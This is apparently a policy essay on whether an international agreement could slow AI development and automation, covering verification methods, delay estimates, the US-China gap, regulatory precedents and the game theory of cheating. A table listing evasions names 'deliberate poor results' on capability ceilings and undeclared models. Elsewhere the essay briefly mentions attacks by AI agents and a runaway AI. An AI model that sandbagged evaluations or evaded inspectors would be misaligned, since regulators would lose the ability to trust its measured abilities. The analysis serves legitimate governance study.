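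A financial auditor looks for records that do not match. Suppose the agreement required a person to spend at least half an hour on each refusal, which for this insurer means four full-time officers. If the payroll showed only one, the auditor would know without visiting that the average refusal got at most seven and a half minutes of review. The auditor could also compare what the insurer paid for AI with what its supplier reported selling.

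Auditors do less well when someone forges the records. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist, although auditors had approved those accounts for years. Audits would also reveal little if the insurer ran a downloaded model itself, because its accounts would show only one computer and a slightly higher electricity bill.

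A labour inspector can see what happens in the office. The ILO's 1947 convention on labour inspection lets inspectors enter workplaces without notice and question staff in private. An inspector could discover that three of the four people on the payroll as officers spend their time selling policies, or that all four approve drafts without opening the file. But an inspector sees only the day of the visit, and some inspections miss even obvious dangers. In 2012, private auditors certified that a clothing factory in Karachi met an international labour standard. Weeks later, more than 250 people died in a fire there.

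The two methods work best together, because inspectors can use payroll records to choose which offices to visit. Inspectors would still have to plant errors in the drafts to learn whether the officers catch mistakes.

Governments could not inspect every claims office abroad, but they could check one another's inspectors. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, already does this for air safety. It audits how well each government supervises its airlines and leaves inspection of the airlines to that government. An agreement on automation could work the same way, with joint visits to a random sample of offices. These checks would still miss work that an insurer sent to a country outside the agreement.

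### Why nuclear inspections work better

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, is an obvious model for checking compliance with an AI agreement. Its inspectors account for the material at each plant by taking the amount at the start of a period, adding what arrived, subtracting what left, and comparing the result with what they measure at the end. Cameras and seals cover the time between visits. For plutonium, the inspectors look for a loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb. When material is ready for use in a weapon, they aim to detect its loss within about a month.

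A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both are difficult to make, and making them leaves traces. In 1992, samples from North Korea showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. AI chips are also difficult to make, and Koopmanschap and Barten think no country could currently produce the most advanced ones in a secret factory. But training a model leaves no lasting trace on the chips used.

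The amount of compute that matters for AI also keeps falling, while a bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did decades ago. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, the draft treaty would have to lower its upper limit a hundredfold in just over four years to keep the same models out of reach. Hidden stocks are less of a problem for AI inspectors, because chips soon become outdated and matter less each year, while plutonium remains usable for far longer.

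Models are even harder to control, because anyone can copy them. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, a country cannot regain control of it. Scher and Thiergart warn that keeping a model in a few secured data centres may be the only chance to monitor how people use it.

The IAEA also does not have to inspect the most powerful countries as an AI agreement would require. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty open only some civilian sites to inspection, and do so voluntarily. Other countries may withdraw material from inspection for certain military uses, such as submarine reactors. A similar exemption for AI could cover a large share of the relevant chips, since armed forces and insurers can use the same ones. Scher and Thiergart advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors can visit the data centres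 without seeing those sites.

Missile treaties are a closer precedent for the United States and China. Under a 1987 agreement, American and Soviet inspectors spent years watching the gates of a missile plant in each other's country. Scher and Thiergart propose the same arrangement for data centres, so that no chip could enter or leave unseen.

The IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, partly because its inspectors mostly visited declared sites. Most countries have since accepted wider inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but Scher notes that no member has used this right.

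In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), a former anti-money-laundering official argues that perfect verification is impossible and that deterrence only requires that cheating be detectable and have serious enough consequences. Several imperfect methods could achieve this together. If satellites, chip records and informers each had a 50% chance of exposing a secret project within a year, and their failures were independent, the project would have a one in eight chance of staying hidden for the year. But a project could evade all three by being small, since it would use few chips and employ few people.

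### Which limits are easiest to check

The ranking below orders the limits from easiest to hardest to check. It is based mostly on how much a foreign government could learn without the other side's help, and then on how many places inspectors would have to visit.

| Rank | Limit | Best evidence | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cap on the power of new data centres | Satellite images, building permits and grid records | Many small sites |
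| 2 | Ban on very large training runs | Chip registry, inspections and slow connections | Hidden chips |
| 3 | Rules on layoffs | Complaints from dismissed workers, court records | Not replacing people who leave |
| 4 | Permits and staffing numbers in licensed trades | Licences, payroll and surprise visits | Contractors abroad |
| 5 | Token tax on large AI companies | Matching sales with customers' accounts | Running a downloaded model |
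| 6 | Ceiling on measured ability | Tests by inspectors inside the company | Undeclared models, deliberate poor results |
| 7 | Ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations | Chip registry and informers | A container of chips |
| 8 | Real human oversight | Planted errors and decision logs | Careful work only during tests |
| 9 | Limits on AI research, including its speed | Resident auditors and informers | A few chips and a copied model |
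| 10 | Human control of weapons | Almost none | New software after the inspection |

A power cap is the easiest rule to check because a 100-megawatt building is hard to hide, although monitoring its power use doesn't reveal what happens inside. Layoff rules are surprisingly easy to check because every violation creates a witness with a reason to complain. Real oversight is much harder to check than staffing numbers, since any inspector can count officers, but measuring their attention requires access to the insurer's system.

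The higher of the two limits on training runs would be easier to check. A very large run needs thousands of chips, which inspectors have a fair chance of finding, while a run just above 10²⁴ operations needs only a hundred chips, given enough time. Negotiators who want a limit that others can check would have to set it higher than Scher and colleagues consider safe, or accept inspections of much smaller sites.

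Weapons are the hardest to check because the same drone can wait for an operator's approval or choose its own targets, depending on its software. For an inspection, a government could install software that requires approval, then replace it afterwards, and few armed forces would let a rival read the code.

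## How much delay a regime could produce

How much a limit delays automation depends on what would determine its pace without the limit, so countries could comply fully and still delay automation very little. A cap on chips has less effect if better training methods are driving progress. A two-year wait for a permit has less effect if insurers would have spent those two years installing the system anyway.

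### The present pace

METR tracks AI progress by estimating each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes successfully half the time. Task length is the time human experts take, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, reported that horizons had been doubling every 218 days, or growing 3.2-fold a year. They have since grown about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revised estimates METR released in 2026.

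At the older pace, a model that could just manage one-day tasks would take about 31 months to reach tasks that take an expert a working month. At the newer pace, it would take about 16 months. The commentary predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' compute and they can no longer raise that share quickly. There was little sign of a slowdown by September, when Amodei described progress as drastically faster since about the summer.

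Progress has also sped up outside METR's software tasks. Epoch AI's index of overall ability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) cite a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that the compute used in frontier training runs grew by a factor of four to five each year. They calculate that better methods also made each unit of compute about 3.5 times as effective every year. Compute growth may slow even without a treaty, because OpenAI's spending projections imply slower growth from about 2028.

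It is harder to say how fast organisations are adopting AI. About 18% of US firms reported using it in the Census Bureau's regular business survey around the end of 2025. In October, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily AI use had more than doubled. That figure counts people rather than firms, and people can use a chatbot every day for personal tasks without automating anyone's job.

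Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think automation will be slow whatever governments do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that inventing a method, building products with it and reorganising work around those products are separate steps, and that the last usually takes decades. Factories needed about forty years to benefit much from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish trying AI from relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

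Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million using the leading systems every week by early 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to this comparison because a personal computer cost far more than a chatbot. Their objection is fair, but figures from 2024 are a poor guide to late 2026, when AI writes three quarters of Google's new code. Software companies can probably adopt AI in months, while an insurer with an old payment system and a cautious regulator may still need years.

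### Delay from limits on development

Compute and better methods multiply each other. If compute grows by a factor g each year and methods improve by a factor a, training becomes X times as effective after

ln X / (ln g + ln a) years

The table uses X = 100. For comparison, OpenAI used about 67 times as much compute to train GPT-4 as it had for GPT-3. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a hundredfold gain would lengthen a model's time horizon about eightfold.

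| Yearly growth | No limit | Compute frozen | Compute frozen, ln a halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values: g = 2.5, a = 3 | 2.3 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Recent estimates: g = 4.5, a = 3.5 | 1.7 years | 3.7 years | 7.4 years |
| Low end for methods: g = 4.5, a = 1.95 | 2.1 years | 6.9 years | 13.8 years |
| High end for methods: g = 4.5, a = 37 | 0.9 years | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

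The last column halves ln a because a freeze would probably slow research too, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. The size of that reduction is a guess. On the recent estimates, a freeze would delay the hundredfold gain by two years if research continued at the same pace, and by almost six if it slowed by that much.

The bottom two rows use the ends of Whitfill and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for progress in methods. Because that interval is so wide, the delay from a freeze alone could be anywhere from under five months to almost five years.

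The fast end looked extreme when published, but it fits the recent pace. If horizons grow tenfold a year while compute grows 4.5-fold, the same arithmetic implies that methods improve about 35-fold a year. But some of that improvement came from using more compute for reinforcement learning, and a compute freeze would soon end that. A freeze now would therefore probably produce more than five months of delay, though nobody can say how much more.

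The draft treaty goes further than a freeze, because its limit of 10²⁴ operations is far below what companies already use. Epoch AI lists speculative estimates of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, both from 2025. If methods improved 3.5-fold a year, developers who kept to the limit would need 3.3 years to match GPT-5 and five years to match Grok 4. If research slowed by half, they would need twice as long. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that neither this limit nor a freeze would by itself halt progress for good, because training data and methods would keep improving.

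### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues built their forecast to see what would happen if companies ran short of money for chips, but their model applies equally well to a treaty. They assume that progress in methods depends only on the compute available for experiments, and they allow for the possibility that ideas get harder to find. In the long run, methods then improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

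Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of downloadable models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family share the same methods but differ in compute. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, at a similar rate in both families, though the gains tapered off slightly among the largest models. They acknowledge that two families are not much evidence.

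They then compared the old trend with the slower compute growth that OpenAI's projections imply. AI would complete one-month tasks half the time by 2029 on the old trend, and by 2033 with slower compute growth. If AI must succeed on 80% of such tasks, the delay is seven years. The delay for one-week tasks is only about two years, because most of the progress they require comes before compute growth slows. If the tapering among large models is real, that delay grows to seven years.

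These dates are already outdated, because Whitfill and colleagues extrapolated from a doubling time of seven months and horizons have grown much faster since. The proportions may hold up better. If a treaty halved the pace of progress from today, an ability two years away would take four years to arrive, and one six months away would take a year. A compute limit would therefore delay distant abilities the most and the next model's abilities very little.

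The forecast depends most on an assumption that Whitfill and colleagues state openly, which is that AI cannot speed up its own development without more compute. They also try a version in which methods depend on research labour as well. In that version, with growth rates as logarithms,

growth of methods = 0.95 × (0.33 × growth of compute + 0.67 × growth of research labour)

Halving compute growth then slows horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, a small difference. But this estimate assumes that all research labour is human, and OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year.

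A complete freeze on compute would produce much less delay if AI does the research. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year under a freeze, methods improve by about 35% a year and the hundredfold gain takes 15 years. If AI researchers multiply the effective labour tenfold each year, methods improve more than fourfold a year and the same gain takes about three years. The tenfold figure is invented, and a freeze would also limit how many AI researchers could run at once, so developers would have to get the increase from cheaper and better models. Stewart reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, so a large increase is at least conceivable.

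A treaty that controlled both compute and research by AI systems might delay automation by a decade or more. A treaty that froze compute but let AI systems do unlimited research would be far easier to verify, but it could delay automation very little.

### Delay from limits on deployment

A permit requirement or notice period delays automation only in the kinds of work it covers. If the rule covers a share s of the work that AI could take over, and delays automation of that share by d years, the average delay across all such work is s·d years.

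Suppose permits covered 30% of automatable work, in licensed trades such as insurance and medicine, and each permit took two years. The average delay across all automatable work would be about seven months. If a quarter of the covered work moved to contractors abroad, the average would fall to a little over five months. If the members of the agreement did only half of the world's automatable work, the worldwide delay would be half that.

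The dispute about adoption matters here because d is only the time the permit adds. An insurer might need 18 months to connect a new model to its payment system and retrain its staff. If it could do this while it waited for the permit, a two-year permit would add only six months, and the average delay would fall from seven months to about two months. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations adapt slowly, most permits would change little in slow-moving trades and would mainly restrain the firms that can adopt quickly.

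A permit delays the automation of each kind of work only once. Automation may go faster for a time after the first approvals, because the models will have improved while insurers waited for permits. To keep increasing the overall delay, regulators would have to make each wait longer than the last.

A tax holds automation back until AI becomes cheaper by the amount of the tax. In the seven-firm example, AI costs 0.3 per position, and a charge of 0.10 cuts automation from 65% to 55%. If the price of AI halved every year, it would fall from 0.3 to 0.2 in about seven months, and firms would again automate 65%. At that rate, a 10% surcharge on tokens would delay automation by only about seven weeks. Lower prices alone could not fully offset a fixed charge of 0.30, because AI would have to become free. A government that wanted a lasting delay would therefore need a large fixed charge, and even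 that would have less effect if AI became easier to install.

Rules that reserve a decision for people, by contrast, have no end date. If officers must decide every refusal, a fifth of the insurer's claims stay with people for as long as the law is in force and the officers actually decide them. These rules would probably account for most of the lasting delay in deployment, but they cover the least work. An agreement could reserve refusals, dismissals and medical diagnoses for people and still allow most office work to be automated.

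### How far outsiders limit the delay

A country outside the agreement would carry on developing AI while the members slowed down. If the members proceed at a fraction r of full speed, and a rival L months behind them continues at full speed, the rival catches up after

L / (1 − r) months

With a lead of seven months and members at half speed, that takes 14 months. The table also includes a complete stop and a 13% slowdown, which is the most that Anthropic's 14-day wait would cause if a company finished a new model every 90 days.

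| Members' lead | Members stop | Members go at half speed | Members go 13% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 30 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 52 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 67 months |

A milder slowdown lasts longer than a complete stop, but it doesn't delay the most advanced AI in the world any further. Without a rival's cooperation, members can delay the frontier by at most their lead over that rival. If they lead by seven months, the rival catches up after they stop completely for seven months or work at half speed for 14. Either way, members give up seven months of progress, and from then on the frontier advances at the rival's pace.

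This ceiling matters for Amodei's proposal. To gain the extra year or two he wants for safety research, members would have to stay at half speed for two to four years. A rival that started seven months behind and worked at full speed would pass them long before then.

The rival might slow down, though. According to The Decoder, the US government has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. A company that learns this way would find progress harder once it had nearly caught up. If the rival moved at three quarters of full speed and the members at half, it would need 28 months to catch up, and the members would gain 14 months rather than seven. But the rival might also acquire chips and researchers that the members no longer used.

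### The gap between the United States and China

America's lead over China matters most today. Epoch AI estimates that it averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14 months. Finke also assumes a seven-month lead.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives similar figures for 2026. CAISI statistically estimates the difficulty of each test question and the ability of each model together, so solving a hard question counts for more. It then finds the date when American models first reached a given Chinese model's level.

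CAISI (2026) used this method in the spring and found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The best American model tested had about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind, or four months on cyberattacks alone.

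Others think the lead has almost disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had caught up with models that had led the American field weeks earlier. It beat them in tests of front-end web development. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the newest models at cyberattacks. A country's lag could therefore range from weeks to many months, depending on the skill.

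Some analysts measure the US-China gap in benchmark scores instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By October it was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. We can't convert these percentages into months. When leading models score close to 100% on a test, the gap in scores can shrink without any change in the gap in ability.

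Estimates of how far Chinese models trail US ones can depend more on the choice of tests than on the date of measurement. DeepSeek's V4 model was about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish, but eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the race, but its results are harder to game because it committed to its tests in advance and kept some of them private. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

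The lead in overall ability in 2026 seems most reasonably estimated at six to eight months. All these comparisons use released models, so the true lead could be longer or shorter depending on what each side has not released. Even a nine-month lead would be far too short for the decades-long halt in the draft treaty.

The calculation changes greatly if China joins the agreement. Finke considers a treaty signed by China and the members of NATO, and expects the remaining countries to be much less able to develop frontier AI. A country outside the treaty would also have to obtain the chips and house them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt centre would take twelve.

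Outsiders would still have the models that anyone can download. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best private models by an average of only four months, according to Epoch AI. The British AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, The Decoder reports. CAISI judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 probably the most capable downloadable model when it came out. China's membership would therefore remove the nearest rival and, if the agreement also stopped new releases of downloadable models, outsiders' best source of models.

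Outsiders can undermine limits on deployment without catching up in AI development. A contractor abroad can process an insurer's claims with a year-old model. Stewart cites an upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon run at once on cheap models, so a shortage of capacity abroad would not protect the insurer's claims officers for long.

### How long regulation has delayed other technologies

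The calculations above depend on invented or disputed inputs, so it helps to look at how much regulation has slowed technologies in the past. Its effect is hard to isolate in most cases, because public opposition, cost and falling demand usually slowed the same technologies.

Genetically modified crops offer the best comparison. American farmers planted modified soybeans on 17% of their soybean land in 1997 and on 94% by 2014. The EU approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that it had caused undue delay. This six-year moratorium does not by itself explain why European farmers still grew almost none of these crops twenty years later. Shoppers also distrusted them, supermarkets removed them from their own brands, and some national governments banned their cultivation. But Europe kept importing modified soy for animal feed, so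 the rules limited planting much more than use. Similarly, a national limit on automated claims could move the work elsewhere without stopping it.

Genetically modified aubergine gives a clearer example of delay caused by regulation rather than weak demand. India's regulator cleared an insect-resistant variety in 2009, but in February 2010 the environment minister imposed a moratorium that had lasted 15 years by 2025. Neighbouring Bangladesh approved the crop in 2013, and farmers there planted it the next year. The technology was the same and the farmers were similar, so the moratorium probably explains most of the difference.

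The timing makes nuclear power a weak example of regulation stopping a technology, though it is often the first one people give. American utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and the accident at Three Mile Island happened only in March 1979. Growth in electricity demand had dropped from about 7% a year to roughly 3%, so utilities no longer needed the plants. After the accident, the regulator alone caused a delay of about a year, during which it issued no new operating licences.

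New safety rules also made reactors slower and more expensive to build. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that costs such as supervising workers, rather than reactor equipment, accounted for over half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Changing safety rules may have caused some of this rise, since workers had to redo what they had already built. France also had a safety regulator, but its state utility kept ordering similar designs, and the country brought more than fifty reactors into service between 1977 and 1993. Regulation probably delayed nuclear power by years in the United States, but weak demand and poor construction management would have slowed it anyway.

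Ports automated slowly, mostly because automation was unprofitable. Rotterdam opened an automated container terminal in 1993, and Los Angeles followed about two decades later. Resistance from dockworkers' unions cannot be the whole explanation, because most ports in countries with weaker unions did not automate either. In a 2018 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, operators of automated terminals reported lower operating costs but also a 7% to 15% fall in productivity, when they had expected a rise. A union contract that bans automation causes no delay while automation is unprofitable, so the current East Coast ban may have had no effect so far. It will start to have one if AI makes port automation cheap and reliable.

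Railway jobs can last for decades after the work they were created for has gone. London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that drove themselves between stations, and it still has a member of staff in every cab. Removing these staff would require new emergency procedures, changes to platforms and an agreement with the unions. In the United States, railways agreed in 1937 to keep a fireman on diesel locomotives, even though these had no fire to tend. An arbitration board let the railways cut most of these jobs from 1964, and in 1972 the union accepted that the rest would disappear as people left.

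The agreement preserved tens of thousands of firemen's positions for a generation but did not slow the spread of diesel. American railways had replaced nearly all their steam locomotives by 1960. The agreement's defenders said that a second person in the cab could watch the track for hazards, and the railways replied that the engineer and the front brakeman already did.

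## Whether states and firms would keep to it

The delays calculated so far depend on members keeping their promises. Railways kept their firemen partly because a union could strike, but no court or police force can make the United States or China obey a treaty. A government will stay in an agreement on AI only while it expects to be worse off outside it.

### What a government gains by cheating

The strongest temptation to break a limit on AI development is military. In a February 2025 paper, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the think tank RAND listed five security problems that human-level AI would raise. One was the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", such as an AI so good at finding flaws in an enemy's computers that a first cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to strike back. Another was that the race to build human-level AI could destabilise relations between countries even if nobody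 succeeded. Even a government that thought such a weapon unlikely would not want to hold back while its rivals pursued one.

International talks do little to restrain states once fighting has started. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives the example of Russia and Ukraine, which both rapidly increased their production and use of drones despite international talks on weapons rules.

A country that breaks a limit on deployment gains mostly market share and tax revenue. If it lets contractors use AI to process foreign insurance claims, for example, it brings in fees from abroad and taxes the contractors' profits. In the seven-firm example, outsiders gained more from a pact than its members did, but the gain from cheating may be small because moderate restraint raised a firm's costs only slightly. A government that discovers this kind of cheating can respond before it has lost much,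 whereas a secret project to build a far stronger model could do lasting damage before anyone noticed.

Fear of cheating can break an agreement even if nobody wants to cheat. Wagman argues that if Beijing restrained its developers but believed American companies were secretly advancing, it would have every reason to defect, and that Washington would reason the same way.

### When holding back is rational

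Whether these temptations are strong enough depends on what leaders believe about the dangers of AI. Suppose two countries each choose to race or hold back. Being ahead is worth A to one country and costs the other the same amount. Racing may also cause a catastrophe that costs each country D. The probability of a catastrophe is p₁ if one country races, p₂ if both do, and zero if neither does. One country's payoffs are:

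| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **This country holds back** | 0 | −A − p₁D |
| **This country races** | A − p₁D | −p₂D |

The next table uses made-up values of 10 for A and 100 for D, which make a catastrophe ten times as bad as losing the race.

| Leaders' belief | p₁ | p₂ | Gain from racing if the other holds back | Gain from racing if the other races | Best choice |
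|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 5% | 10% | +5 | +5 | Race |
| High risk | 20% | 25% | −10 | +5 | Do what the other does |
| High risk, and much higher if both race | 20% | 35% | −10 | −5 | Hold back |

When the risk is low, the countries are in the same prisoner's dilemma as the competing firms. Both race and get −10, although both could have had 0. When the risk is high, each country prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but are each tempted to chase a hare. In a stag hunt, inspections that reassure both sides may be enough, whereas a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties.

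The boundary between the two games is p₁ = A/D, or 10% in this example. An agreement is still fragile when p₁ is just above this boundary. If p₁ is 12% and p₂ is 17%, a country should hold back only if it is at least 71% confident that the other will. If the probabilities are 20% and 25%, it needs to be only 33% confident, so greater fear of AI can make up for some lack of trust.

An agreement will work only if both leaders are worried. If one puts p₁ at 5% and the other at 20%, the first will race, and the second will then race as well. A leader who sees no danger has no reason to negotiate, since in this model the agreement would prevent nothing. The model leaves out what both countries lose by waiting, such as earlier medical treatments. Counting those losses would make an agreement less attractive.

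Dasdan argues that AI development is a trap of the first kind if each actor does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone held back. The paper notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races as traps of both kinds. The paper's heuristic "Tragedy Index" ranks the governance of transformative AI as a harder coordination problem than climate change or nuclear weapons. The ranking rests on Dasdan's own judgements of how severe each condition is, so it is better read as an informed opinion than as a measurement.

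Countries can sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma by threatening to retaliate, and Dasdan derives an exact condition under which a simple threat works. The textbook version for two players shows what matters. Suppose the low-risk countries choose again every year, and each will race for good once it catches the other racing. A cheat gains 5 a year until the other country notices and then loses 10 a year. If each year counts δ times as much as the one before, and cheating stays hidden for m years, the threat deters cheating when

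δᵐ ≥ 5/15

If leaders value each year at 0.9 times the year before (δ = 0.9), the threat of retaliation deters cheating even if the cheating would stay hidden for ten years. But leaders who expect the race to be decided soon will care much less about later years, and if δ is 0.5, inspectors have to discover cheating within about 19 months for the threat to work. The threat fails completely if a secret project could win a lead so large that the other country could no longer retaliate.

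### The case that slowing must fail

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, argues that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable. He wrote that the method for building powerful AI is so simple that if one company did not build it, others would do so nearly as fast. He argued that even if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would continue, because the technology is too valuable and nobody could enforce a promise to stop. Semafor summarised the essay as saying that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

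Amodei thought a small slowdown was possible, because export controls on chips could hold authoritarian countries back for a few years and democracies could use some of that time to build AI more carefully.

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, argued in an October 2025 essay that full automation is inevitable because inventions tend to appear once the technologies they depend on exist. Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, and societies with no contact with each other have developed many of the same tools. The founders also argued that a country that refuses a technology with large economic or military benefits falls behind those that adopt it.

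This argument is about whether automation will happen, while an agreement to slow it would affect its timing. India's moratorium on genetically modified aubergine delayed the crop there, though it could not keep it out of Bangladesh. The founders also have a commercial interest in their conclusion, but they are right that a delay is hard to maintain against a rival that benefits from ending it.

By September, Amodei wanted to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and because of the attacks by OpenAI's agents. He now argued that a coordinated slowdown could give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. Altman and Musk's agreement also weakened one of the January reasons, since other leading companies were at least willing to say they would slow down too.

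The change was smaller than it looked. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build it first, and he still wanted export controls.

The other reasons from January mostly still hold. A rival outside the agreement can keep going, and the members' lead over it limits how much delay they can achieve alone. Evaluators inside companies now provide some of the enforcement that was missing in January, but only where a government lets them in. The spread of downloadable models supports the claim that others can follow quickly.

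### What governments did after September

President Donald Trump rejected the proposal within days. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told journalists at his golf resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins. He also dismissed guardrails on AI, saying the United States needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News, 2026). In the model's terms, Trump was describing a large A and saying very little about p₁.

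Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Chinese state media called the same proposal an American strategy to contain China, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option. Washington and Beijing each thought a slowdown would help the other. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes a divided and inactive US Congress and thinks major legislation or global cooperation is unlikely before a serious incident.

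Two weeks later, Trump signed a safety accord with Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's company (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026). The firms promised internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes these promises as voluntary. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, reports that the accord creates no legally binding rules, although Open Magazine says that the White House was considering giving it legal force. A company could keep all of the promises without slowing down, because they concern how carefully it works.

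US and Chinese officials also met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, and their governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China's commerce ministry said the two countries then held their first AI dialogue within their trade talks (Global Times (2026), in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). A dispute over tariffs could therefore also interrupt the talks about AI.

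Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that during Xi's visit to the United States in late September, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, say the proposal covers incidents that threaten national security. If Beijing warned that an attack came from a runaway AI, Washington might not treat the attack as an act of war. Neither country would learn from the channel how quickly the other was developing AI.

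Before another meeting in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Shared tests would help negotiators set a ceiling on measured ability, because they cannot agree on a limit until they agree on how to measure it. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

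China supports international rules in principle. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes China courting other countries with open-source AI. A limit on development would conflict with that strategy because it would probably have to restrict the release of the strongest downloadable models. China would also have little reason to accept a slowdown while American export controls remain, unless it got something in return. Amodei wants to keep the controls while negotiating, which is easier to justify to American officials than to Chinese ones.

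The United Nations has mainly built institutions for advice and discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can assess risks but cannot set limits. The weapons talks described earlier ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

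The EU joined September's call for meaningful human oversight only weeks after postponing its own oversight rules. By early December 2026, no government had accepted an international limit on the pace of AI development or deployment.

### Companies under pressure

A company that wants to slow down may still find it hard. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares while telling investors of a potential market worth more than $30 trillion. Investors who buy shares on that basis expect fast growth. If they discount future profits by 15% a year, delaying all those profits by a year cuts the company's value by 13%, even if its competitors slow down too. Managers and employees paid in shares would also lose money.

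A listing also helps oversight in some ways. Listed companies must tell investors about serious risks, and investors can sue if the description is misleading. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows its directors to weigh its public purpose against profit. That status protects them from some lawsuits, but it doesn't oblige them to slow down, and shareholders can still sell.

Past pledges suggest that companies hesitate to bind themselves when their competitors do not. Under its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training if its safeguards were not ready. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Both companies were describing a stag hunt, in which each would restrain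 itself if it could be sure the others would too.

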